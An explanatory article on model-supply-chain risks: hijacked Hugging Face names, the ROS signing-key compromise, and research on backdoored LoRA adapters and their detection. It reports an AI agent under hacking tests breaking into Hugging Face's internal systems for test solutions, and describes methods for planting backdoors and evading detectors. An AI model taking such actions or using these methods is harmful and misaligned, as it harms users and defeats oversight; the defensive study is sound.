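A modest download count is not reassuring either. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the most popular of the five models with altered chat templates that Malspark found in November had 1,488 downloads. That count does not separate downloads made before the template changed on 26 November from those made after.

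### When a name changes hands

A careful user can spot that Open-OSS is not openai, but careful reading doesn't help if the correct name now belongs to someone else.

Nobody can register a Hub account name while it is in use, but the name becomes available again if its owner deletes the account. The next person to register it can then upload models under the same names as before. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, show in *Model Namespace Reuse* that programs requesting the old model then receive the new owner's files.

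If the original owner deleted the account, programs that used its models would stop working, which would give their developers a reason to investigate. A transfer is more dangerous because the programs may keep working throughout. When an owner moves a model to another account, the Hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The redirect still works if the owner then deletes the old account, but once a stranger registers that account name and uploads a model to the old address, users get the stranger's model.

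Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that let customers run models from the Hub. Google's Vertex AI still offered several models as verified after their owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, though the container had limited reach. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the system running the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

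Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Some projects used such a name as a default setting, so a user could depend on it without typing it. The researchers describe no case of a criminal exploiting the problem.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also discussed the problem with Hugging Face, but their report mentions no corresponding change to the Hub and concludes that the risk "still exists". The report deals with deleted accounts, so it is unclear whether changing a username also makes the old one available. It is safest to assume that someone else can take any abandoned name on the Hub.

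### A good adapter with the wrong base model

Namespace reuse could make a harmless adapter dangerous without anyone touching the adapter itself, because its configuration identifies the base model by name.

Suppose the lawyer had trained her contract adapter on a start-up's legal model, example-startup/legal-7b. A larger company buys the start-up, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Her adapter still works because the Hub redirects requests for the old name to the model's new location. A year later, a stranger registers example-startup and uploads a different model called legal-7b. The next person to load the adapter applies the lawyer's matrices to the stranger's model.

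The adapter's files and checksums would be unchanged, and it would keep its download count. If the lawyer had signed the files, the signature would still be valid. The stranger could add a backdoor to a copy of the original model, so that the adapter still fitted and most answers looked right. Malicious code would still have to get past the loader's safeguards for pickle files and remote code, but a backdoor in the weights would not.

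Specifying the base model's exact commit would prevent the switch, since the stranger could not put different files under the same commit identifier. Hugging Face's sample configurations do not specify one. This scenario is an inference from how the Hub and the loading software work, as the Unit 42 demonstrations used whole models rather than adapters.

### The 2019 attack on the ROS build farm

Attackers can also compromise the registry itself. In 2019, an intruder broke into the machine running the build farm for ROS 1, the earlier generation of ROS. According to *Security issue on ROS build farm*, a forum post by team member gerkey, the intruder had enough access to reach the private signing key and push packages to the public repository. With a copy of the key, an attacker could sign a malicious package and apt would accept it as genuine.

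The team had no reason to believe the intruder had done either, but could not rule it out. It took the machine offline and created a new key. The ROS 2 build farm had been using the same key, so the team replaced it there too.

It then rebuilt all the packages for four ROS distributions from source. The response took about a week and a half. Users had to add the new key by hand and were also told to remove the exposed one. Anyone who forgot to remove it would have gone on trusting packages signed with it.

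The team moved packages for distributions it no longer supported to a separate archive without rebuilding them. It signed that archive's indexes with a different key and left users to assess the risk. Those packages therefore had a valid signature, although nobody could be certain that the intruder had not altered them.

The team investigated with help from independent security experts and found no sign of anything beyond a routine attack by a group looking for computing power to hijack. But gerkey wrote that the team was "unlikely to ever be able to completely rule out malicious interference" in the packaging process. An intruder with that much access may be able to remove traces as well as add packages, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring.

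### The key that expired in 2021

In the hurry to replace the key, nobody changed the default expiry date, so the new public key expired two years later, on 29 May 2021. People trying to install or update ROS packages got verification errors, although nothing was wrong with the packages.

According to *Post-mortem* (Scott and nuclearsandwich, 2021), the team had noticed the expiry date earlier and resolved to review how it managed its keys, but never did. (*Post-mortem* dates the key's creation to 2018, but the announcements of the key are from 2019.) To fix the problem quickly, the team kept the same private key and published a new public one, valid until June 2025. The ROS build farm itself did not import the new public key automatically.

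Scott and nuclearsandwich say the key's expiry did not affect the security of ROS or the integrity of its packages. It did stop developers from getting good software. I suspect such failures also weaken security a little over time. To a user in a hurry, an expired key and a tampered package both look like a failed signature check, and the quickest way past either is to turn off the check.

The team planned to keep a root key in a physically secure place and derive a separate key from it for each archive. If an intruder stole one archive's key, the team could replace it without changing the others. The 2019 intrusion had forced a change on both build farms because they shared a key.

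### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agent was running on OpenAI models, which the company had been testing for hacking ability. The models were looking for the test's solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles for running software) were clean.

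Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content the agent accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agent also read some records of searches. Hugging Face concluded that the intrusion affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

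Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that besides the five datasets, the agent got into an internal database, production clusters and some source-code repositories, and that it obtained permission to write as well as read. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but Dubach points out that the agent may still have been able to make one.

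There is therefore no evidence that anyone received an altered adapter because of this intrusion. But the agent was searching for test solutions, and another intruder might have used the same access to try to poison popular models. The public accounts do not show whether Hugging Face's controls would have stopped such an attempt.

Recovery could also be harder than it was for ROS. Hugging Face could not simply rebuild adapters from source, so it would have to rely on backups or on publishers who had kept copies. If a publisher had signed the adapter with a key stored outside the Hub, users could at least detect a replacement, because an intruder on the Hub could not forge the signature.

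### What each signal proves

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | Someone with access to that account published the files | Who controls the account now, and whether it has changed hands |
| Downloads, likes and trending position | The Hub recorded that much activity | Whether real people were responsible, which version they got and whether they ran it |
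| An old reference that still works | The Hub has files at that address, or redirects to some | Whether they are the original files |
| Signature on a ROS archive | Someone with the archive's key signed its package lists | Whether an intruder had the key or had altered the packages before signing |
| Publisher's own signature on an adapter | Someone with the publisher's key signed those exact files | Whether the adapter is safe, and which base model it will run on |

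Several of these signals together may be only slightly better evidence than one if the same person can produce them all. A single attacker could have arranged the name, the model card and the popularity of Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The card's link to OpenAI's PDF proved nothing, because anyone can link to OpenAI. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository would be much better evidence, because a stranger on the Hub cannot add one. The link must be current, though, since an old one may lead to a name that someone else now controls.

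## Can an adapter that holds only numbers be malicious?

An adapter that holds only numbers can be malicious, at least in the laboratory. Several research groups have built weight adapters that do a useful job and also contain a backdoor, and some of these backdoors worked on more than 99% of the inputs meant to trigger them. The backdoors don't depend on any code running when the adapter loads, so neither the safetensors format nor a malware scan stops them.

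### How one file holds a skill and a backdoor

As a model processes text, each weight matrix receives a list of numbers, x, that represents the text at that point. Each row of a LoRA adapter's matrix A measures how strongly x points in one direction, and the matching column of B is what the adapter adds to the output in response. Leaving out the constant scaling factor, the correction from a rank-2 adapter is:

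BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the rows of A, and b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B.

Suppose a₁ = (1, 0, 0) responds to contract language and a₂ = (0, 0, 1) responds to a trigger phrase. For an ordinary contract, x might be (2, 1, 0). Then a₁·x is 2 and a₂·x is 0, so the adapter adds only 2b₁, the useful correction. If the trigger phrase changes x to (2, 1, 3), the adapter also adds 3b₂, which can push the model towards the attacker's answer.

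Real adapters are messier because training spreads each behaviour over many rows and layers, but they have plenty of room for a malicious one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, call the values that A produces "inline neurons". A rank-16 chatbot adapter that they attacked has 3,584 of them, 16 for each of seven matrices in each of 32 layers.

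An adapter's backdoor can depend on weights that its useful skill doesn't need. In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B to mention Amazon when answering questions about OpenAI, and it did so 92.5% of the time. They then removed the adapter's corrections to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the model that process each piece of text separately. After that, the adapter mentioned Amazon only 35% of the time, while its maths score stayed about the same as a clean adapter's.

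Removing those corrections does not disable every backdoor. Three of the adapters that Chen and colleagues attacked modify only the attention layers, which relate pieces of text to each other, and their backdoors still worked.

### Why ordinary tests pass

Benchmark designers do not know an attacker's trigger. If none of their questions contains it, the test measures the adapter's skill without activating the backdoor. Asking more questions helps only if some of them contain the trigger or something close to it.

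In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues found that adapters they had infected with a backdoor produced the attacker's text on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. They also asked 30 volunteers to compare clean and infected models on ten ordinary questions. The volunteers rated the infected models' answers slightly higher and could hardly tell which model was which.

Attackers can train a malicious adapter to behave normally when it isn't carrying out an attack. Red Hat used 270 training examples to make an adapter that leaks drug research. In 130 of them, the model saw confidential research and secretly emailed it to an outsider. The other 140 taught normal behaviour, including 45 in which the model sent a legitimate email to a colleague. Users would soon notice a model that could no longer send ordinary emails.

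### Three ways to make an infected adapter

An attacker can train a new adapter on a mixture of useful and poisoned examples, or download a popular adapter and train it further on poisoned examples. The attacker can also train the backdoor separately and add it to somebody else's finished adapter.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared all of these in *LoRATK*, the final version of the 2024 paper. They assumed an attacker who has no special access but can download the base model and other people's adapters, and who has a set of poisoned examples. When a chosen word or phrase appeared, their backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse ordinary requests.

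The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over several adapter layouts. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker intended. It varied with the task, so the last column gives a range.

| Adapter | Commonsense score | Coding score | Medical score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.5 | 43.7 | 65.0 | – |
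| New, trained on a mixture | 87.4 | 16.9 | 64.9 | 99.6–100% |
| Copy, trained further on poisoned examples | 41.3 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 99.7–99.9% |
| Backdoor added to the same layers as the skill | 85.9 | 18.6 | 60.2 | 55–96% |
| Backdoor added only to the feed-forward layers | 84.8 | 34.9 | 62.7 | 96–99.6% |

Training a copy further planted the backdoor almost perfectly but ruined the skill. The resulting adapter scored 41.3 on the commonsense questions, below the 70.4 the model scored with no adapter, so a user would be better off without it. Training on a mixture worked very well for two of the tasks and badly for coding. A likely reason, according to *JailbreakLoRA* (2026), is that the useful task and the attack are largely unrelated, so they tend to interfere during training.

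Adding a backdoor only to the feed-forward layers gave the best compromise, although it lowered the coding score by nearly nine points. That loss offers some protection if the clean original is available, since a careful user who tested both would choose the original. But a user who finds only the infected copy can't make that comparison, and may just see a coding adapter that is better than some others.

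### One backdoor in many adapters

Adding a finished backdoor to existing adapters also takes the least work for an attacker who wants many victims. In May 2025 the Hub listed 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone. An attacker could train one backdoor, add it to all of them with simple arithmetic, and upload the results as improved versions.

At first, when every poisoned example ended in the same insult, the backdoor survived the merge only 0.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues then used another language model to vary the insults, for less than a dollar, and the success rate rose to about 28%. Confining the backdoor to the feed-forward layers had a larger effect, raising the average success rate for commonsense adapters from 55% to 96% across the three kinds of backdoor.

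The 2024 paper had already shown that an infected adapter could keep its skill, and that the attack needed only 1% to 2% as many poisoned examples as were used to teach that skill. But it tested just two adapters, for coding and maths, on a model that is now old. The 2025 version made the backdoor reusable and tested it on newer models.

The results varied by model. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the backdoor worked about 97% of the time. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the researchers' recommended method worked 99% of the time in coding and medical adapters but only 73% of the time in commonsense ones. The coding score also fell from 34.3 to 26.3.

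### Adapters that misuse tools

In work presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Dong and colleagues asked whether an adapter could make a model act against its user. They assumed an attacker who has a single consumer graphics card and cannot see what the victim types, but can guess what sort of adapter the victim wants.

An attacker can use two methods, POLISHED and FUSION, to make a malicious adapter. In POLISHED, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the malicious answer fit naturally into the text. FUSION needs no examples of the useful task. The attacker trains an adapter so heavily on the trigger that it is almost useless for anything else, then adds it to a good adapter.

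For the main demonstration, they gave a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model the ability to run commands on a computer. The trigger was a request to download and install VS Code, a popular code editor. They tried 100 paraphrases of this request, and with a FUSION adapter the model downloaded and ran the attacker's script, a harmless "hello world" program, in 86% of cases. It never did so for unrelated commands. The same approach could in principle be used against a robot that takes its commands from a language model.

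FUSION and POLISHED were less successful in other tests. FUSION never succeeded in sending phishing emails, although ordinary poisoning worked up to 63% of the time. In a medical adapter for the Chinese model ChatGLM2-6B, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, ordinary poisoning made the model recommend an invented drug in more than 92.5% of triggered answers, while POLISHED, the researchers' refined method, did so in less than 20%. The infected LLaMA models lost at most 0.04 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge scored from 0 to 1.

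Dong and colleagues also tried three defences:

- They examined the largest singular values of each adapter's matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. The infected adapters clustered together, but clean adapters trained with the same settings fell in the same place. The method was detecting the settings rather than the backdoor.
- They sent each model 600 prompts of the kind likely to contain a trigger. The most vulnerable model gave the attacker's text for only 22 of them. Those 22 had similar wording, however, so a search that kept refining its most suspicious prompts might find the trigger.
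- They trained the infected adapters further on clean examples, for up to twice as long as the original training. The backdoors still worked most of the time.

Red Hat's September 2026 reproduction of a demonstration by a group called originsec suggests that a tool-using backdoor does not require a large model. The reproduction used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, and an adapter with 8.8 million trained numbers. Before leaking the research, the model generated reasons for doing so in a block of text that the chat software hid from the user.

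Red Hat tried four prompts. With the adapter attached, the model leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential research and behaved properly on the other two. The base model behaved properly on all four. The test shows that the attack can work, but four prompts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and Red Hat does not give one.

The same demonstration showed that an attacker could infect a model without persuading its owner to download anything. The model-serving program vLLM has a setting that lets anyone who can reach the server attach an adapter while it is running. The setting is off by default and carries a warning in the source code that it is for local development only, but Red Hat notes that it is sometimes enabled on production servers. An intruder could attach a malicious adapter, use it and remove it in three requests, without changing any file on the server.

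### Infecting an adapter without its training data

Publishers often keep their training data private, which makes it harder to alter an adapter without damaging its skill. Chen and colleagues found a way to do this using only what a typical Hub page provides: the weights, the configuration and a description of the task.

First, a strong language model writes sample inputs for the task, and the target adapter answers them. The attack software keeps an input only if it activates inline neurons that earlier inputs did not, and stops when new inputs no longer do so. For the four main adapters, this took between 330 and 1,520 samples. The attacker then uses the samples to train a heavily poisoned adapter.

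Finally, the software measures how much each inline neuron in the original adapter contributes to the normal task. It then blends the two adapters, keeping more of the original in the neurons that matter most and more of the poisoned one in the rest. The attacker can adjust the blend later without retraining.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six public adapters. A false trigger means that the backdoor's behaviour appeared although the trigger was absent.

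| Adapter's task | Attack success rate | False triggers | Task score, clean | Task score, infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether text is safe | 82% | 7% | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| General chat | 78% | 35% | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Masking personal information | 77% | 18% | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Answering medical questions | 67% | 34% | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Writing Russian satirical news (lower scores are better) | 94% | 14% | 2.334 | 2.172 |
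| Turning questions into database queries | 94% | 26% | 0.936 | 0.931 |

The infected adapters kept nearly all of their skills, and three did slightly better than the originals. False triggers are a serious weakness of the attack, though. The chat adapter was meant to speak badly of Joe Biden, but its backdoor also activated in about a third of the tests that did not mention him. False triggers were rarer when the test inputs were less like the trigger, so everyday use might produce fewer, but users would probably still start to complain.

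A more aggressive version of the attack raised the success rate on the first four adapters to 86–96%, but it also raised the false trigger rate to 23–75%.

The published success rates are hard to compare. When Chen and colleagues tested FUSION on their first four adapters, it worked only 21% to 64% of the time, far below most of the rates its inventors reported. Liu and colleagues found that FUSION's backdoor usually worked but often damaged the skill more than their own method did, though FUSION did better in some tests with Mistral. Each group chose the settings for its rivals' methods as well as its own, so the results are weak evidence about which attack is best, though they show much more clearly that several quite different methods work.

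### Image adapters

Lyu and colleagues wanted an adapter for an image model that drew good cars when asked for "a car" but drew a cat, a dog or a plane when asked for "a cool car". Simply mixing poisoned pictures into the training data worked only about 5% of the time. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so training on both pushed the adapter's small matrices in opposite directions.

Their solution, MasqLoRA, also changes how the model encodes the trigger. It trains the adapter to move the model's internal representation of "cool" in this phrase close to that of the target, such as "cat", and away from "car". The rest of the model then draws a cat as it normally would. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging what the pictures showed. Ordinary requests for cars still produced pictures that matched the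 prompt almost as well as a clean adapter's.

The researchers also infected adapters for artistic styles such as cyberpunk and pixel art. Adding "high-quality" to the request made these adapters produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images 75% to 88% of the time.

### When adapters work together

People often use several adapters at once. The llama_ros example, for instance, attaches two to the same model at half strength. Their corrections to a weight matrix simply add up:

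W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Each s is an adapter's strength, including the usual scaling factor. The resulting behaviours do not add up in the same way. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so one adapter changes the input that the other works on. A language model also chooses a single next word at a time. A correction slightly too weak to change that choice has no visible effect, while a slightly stronger one can change the whole answer.

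Chen and colleagues blended a heavily poisoned adapter with the clean safety judge in three fixed proportions. As the poisoned share rose, the backdoor's success rate went from 16% to 39% and then to 83%. Testing such an adapter at low strength may therefore not show how it will behave at higher strength.

Combining adapters can also hide a backdoor. When used alone, the overtrained adapter in FUSION may be noticeable because it produces the attacker's text in response to ordinary questions. Adding a good adapter reduces that effect but leaves the response to the trigger largely intact.

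Sometimes combining adapters weakens or disables the backdoor instead. Dong and colleagues found that an ordinary poisoned adapter's backdoor worked almost every time when the adapter was used alone, but never worked when they combined it with some other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. When Lyu and colleagues stacked four infected image adapters for objects, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts noticeably less well. With four style adapters, the success rate fell from 81% to 66%.

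Testing each adapter separately does not test how they behave together. Mathematically, two adapters could each behave well alone but cause harm when combined.

### Would anyone set off the trigger?

Some of the triggers in these studies are everyday language. People who use image generators often ask for "high-quality" pictures, and a pharmaceutical researcher would almost have to mention confidential compounds. An attacker who chooses a common trigger will reach many victims, but those victims are also more likely to notice the attack. A style adapter that produced violent images whenever someone asked for high quality would probably get a bad reputation within days. A topic that few people discuss, such as one company's research, would be a safer trigger for the attacker.

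A fixed sentence seems less practical as a trigger because a user is unlikely to type it by chance, but sometimes the attacker supplies the text. For example, the infected safety judge labels malicious content as safe when it contains a certain sentence, which whoever writes the content can add. Dong and colleagues mention that an attacker could also hide the trigger in documents that the victim will process, or recommend the phrase in the adapter's description.

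Contract summaries would be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose an adapter leaves out penalty clauses whenever a contract contains a particular, innocent-looking sentence. The lawyer using the adapter would never type that sentence, but the other side's lawyers could put it in their draft. Testing the adapter on a hundred old contracts would not reveal the problem unless one of them contained the sentence.

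### Further training and other base models

A backdoor can survive changes that a user makes for other reasons. FUSION's backdoor survived further training on clean examples, and it worked 80% to 100% of the time on four fine-tuned relatives of LLaMA, each in three sizes. Backdoors made by ordinary poisoning worked 0% to 92% of the time, so survival depends heavily on how the attacker made the adapter.

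All of those models descend from the same base. There is little reason to expect an adapter's skill or its backdoor to work properly on an unrelated model. An attacker who wanted to reach users of both Llama and Qwen would probably have to train a backdoor for each, which would not cost much.

The results that Dong and colleagues got with the original LLaMA may also not hold for current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that those that edit a model's weights directly had lost much of their effect on modern open models. A backdoor reported to carry over almost perfectly from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. However, LoRATK and Red Hat's demonstration show that models more recent than the original LLaMA are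 still vulnerable.

Li and colleagues also found that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a chat model's refusal of dangerous requests. An adapter can therefore make a model less safe even if its publisher meant well.

### Has anyone found one in the wild?

None of these studies reports a backdoored weight adapter used against real victims. Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their findings and, on its advice, looked through the reports on huntr, a site that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software. They found no reports of such an adapter.

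The closest real case is test-lora-weights, the fake LoRA adapter that Ali and Case found on the Hub, but its harm came from code in its files, not from the numbers.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. No scanner on the Hub tests behaviour, so a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed until a victim worked out what had happened. On the other hand, attackers have had easier options. A malicious script or pickle file can steal passwords as soon as someone runs or loads it, whereas a backdoored adapter has to attract users, encounter its trigger and then do something worth the attacker's effort. That last step gets easier as people let their models read email, open files and run commands.

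## How well can backdoored adapters be detected?

Detectors catch nearly all backdoored adapters of the kinds they were built to recognise, but they can miss all of those made by an unfamiliar method. Some detectors inspect an adapter's weights without running the model. Others run the model on chosen inputs and look for suspicious answers.

### Singular values

A LoRA adapter's correction, BA, amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. Its largest singular value is how much it amplifies the pattern it responds to most strongly. The second largest is the most it amplifies any pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. A rank-16 correction has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

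A backdoor is a strong response to a narrow kind of input, so it might concentrate an adapter's strength in one direction. Suppose one rank-4 adapter has singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, while another has four values of about 1.73. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the two adapters are equally strong overall. But the first has 75% of its strength (9 out of 12) in one direction, compared with 25% for the second.

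*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that uses five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which measures overall size (the square root of 12, or 3.46, for both adapters above)
- the share of the strength that is concentrated in the strongest direction
- the entropy, which is higher when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis, which is higher when a few values are extreme

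The latest version of the method calculates these for four attention matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the adapter if the total is above a threshold. The weights and the threshold come from adapters already known to be clean or poisoned.

The first version, from February 2026, covered only Llama-3.2-3B and used 500 adapters, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. It reached 97% accuracy on a separate test set, correctly classifying 49 of 50 clean adapters (a 2% false-positive rate) and 48 of 50 poisoned ones (96% sensitivity). The latest version adds Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B and reports 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for all three models. Each new model family still needs its own labelled examples, because the statistics differ more between families than between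 clean and poisoned adapters.

The perfect score applies to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector. It also depends on which layer the detector reads. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separation between clean and poisoned adapters was 0.79 in layer 21, which the detector reads, but only 0.07 in layer 9.

The detector also does not examine the feed-forward layers, where Liu and colleagues put their most practical backdoor. Adding that backdoor to someone else's adapter would leave the attention matrices unchanged, so the detector would calculate the same 20 numbers for the infected copy as for the original. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a test result.

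### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) inspect an adapter's weights by feeding the correction itself into a neural network, without first reducing it to a few statistics. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 grids of 4096 by 4096 numbers, two from each of the model's 32 layers. They also released a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for testing detectors.

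PEFTGuard was usually 98% to 100% accurate across seven base models when the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters. A base model whose matrices have different dimensions needs a new classifier, but 100 adapters were enough to train one to 97% accuracy.

Backdoors were much harder to detect when the detector hadn't been trained on their kind. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger in adapters that sort news stories: rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. A detector trained only on rare-word triggers was 50% accurate on each of the others, no better than guessing. Training on three kinds of trigger at once, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. Training on varied triggers clearly helps, but all of these adapters did the same task on the same base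 model.

Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on a harder case, their own attack, which blends a poisoned adapter into a clean one. For all four targets, PEFTGuard labelled every adapter clean, including the poisoned ones. They also tested LLMScan, which monitors a model's internal computation as it runs. LLMScan caught 72% and 89% of the poisoned adapters for the two targets triggered by a fixed sentence, but only 22% and 25% for the two triggered by a topic. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the clean adapters.

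An attacker can also target the detector. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same public data, then makes small changes to a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. With one such method at its strongest setting, every adapter evaded the real PEFTGuard. Accuracy on the adapter's normal task fell only from 97.1% to 96.9%, but the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%.

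Sun and colleagues regard that loss as a considerable setback for the attacker. It may be a smaller one than they suggest, because the success rates varied so widely that the backdoor probably survived almost intact in some adapters and nearly disappeared in others. An attacker could make several adapters and publish one in which the backdoor still worked.

### Probing with related triggers

Behavioural testing is difficult because the tester does not know the trigger. However, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that testing an input close to the trigger may be enough.

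Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to label prompts as harmless or as "injections", meaning attempts to slip unauthorised instructions into an AI system. The backdoor made the adapter label an injection as harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the backdoor to work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

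The backdoor also responded to triggers that were not in the training data. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated it 96% of the time, or 90% when they had no section number. Citations of other standards in the same format activated it only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalization (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit).

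The behavioural detector uses this spread in three steps:

1. It takes test prompts that the adapter should label as injections.
2. It puts a phrase in front of each prompt and records how often the adapter now calls the prompt harmless. It repeats this for 21 phrases.
3. It calculates the average rate across all the phrases, and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A high value for either is suspicious.

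For a clean adapter, the highest rate was 2% and the average was close to zero. For an adapter with a strong backdoor, the highest rate was 100%, 70 percentage points above the average of 30%.

Lelle tested the method on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters. It detected all 30 even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list of phrases, because the list still contained other RFC citations. When the list had no RFC citations, it detected 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. The adapters it missed had weak backdoors, made with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

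A second trigger, a phrase claiming an administrator's authorisation, was harder to find. The model learned to respond to most of the phrase as a unit, so unrelated phrases had almost no effect. When the list contained nothing similar to the trigger, the gap was larger for a clean adapter than for two of the three poisoned ones. The average did slightly better. It flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

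Searching for triggers automatically might reduce the need to guess them. In a small trial, Lelle used a random search that repeatedly improved its best candidates, and the search separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle describes this as the easiest version of the task.

### Why one detector carried over to other models

Lelle also built a weight detector, which measures how much the size of the correction varies across an adapter's 196 modified matrices. It runs in less than a second on an ordinary processor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it perfectly separated the same 34 adapters into poisoned and clean, but the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

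That margin disappeared on Qwen2.5-7B. At this size, the choice of random starting numbers for training affected the score more than the poisoning did. Even the best of 19 weight statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama-3.2-1B, the original statistic failed but the average size of the corrections worked, at least for three clean and three poisoned adapters.

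The detector also failed when the adapter's rank changed. The threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Setting a new threshold for each rank fixes this, but no new threshold made the detector work on Qwen2.5-7B.

The behavioural detector worked on both of the other models with its original thresholds. It counts changed answers, and an irrelevant phrase seldom changes a clean adapter's answer, whatever the size of the adapter's weights. On Llama, the backdoor was triggered by "per" instead of "RFC", so even the nonsense control phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set it off. The detector still flagged the adapter because so many phrases changed its answers.

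The evidence for this is limited, though, because Lelle tested only one clean adapter on each of the two new models. The method also needs a task with a recognisable wrong answer. A tester can easily count injections labelled as harmless, but someone testing a general chatbot would not know whether to look for insults, a brand name or a leaked document.

The results of the two weight studies partly conflict. Lelle found that the overall size of the correction helped identify backdoored adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than guessing. The spectral method relies on both size and concentration. The studies used different models, tasks and matrices, so both results could be right.

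Another explanation is that a detector trained on one laboratory's adapters might learn how that laboratory makes them, since Dong and colleagues found earlier that singular values reflected an adapter's training settings and not its backdoor. Testing the detector on adapters from many unrelated publishers would help show whether this is so.

### A hypothetical registry

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious adapters are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 97% of the malicious adapters but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to the results of the first spectral test.

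| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 1,998 | 2,095 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 97,902 | 97,905 |

Only 97 of the 2,095 alarms (4.6%) are real. If the registry blocked every flagged adapter, it would block nearly 2,000 harmless ones and wrongly accuse their publishers. If it only displayed warnings, users would soon learn to ignore them, as JFrog argues they do with the Hub's malware labels.

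The detector is more useful for deciding what to examine next. If the registry ran a second detector with the same error rates on the 2,095 flagged adapters, and the two detectors' mistakes were independent, about 94 malicious adapters and 40 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 70% of the alarms would be real. The mistakes would probably overlap, though, since Lelle found a correlation of 0.74 between a behavioural score and a weight score. Lelle's combined detector also flags an adapter if *either* score is high, which catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms.

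A company checking ten adapters from the same registry is in a better position. It would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one false alarm, and if it did, it could choose another adapter or train its own. If an adapter passed, the chance that it was malicious would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 33,000, but only if the attacker used a method the detector can recognise. PEFTGuard never caught the attack by Chen and colleagues, so a pass from PEFTGuard would not make that attack any less likely.

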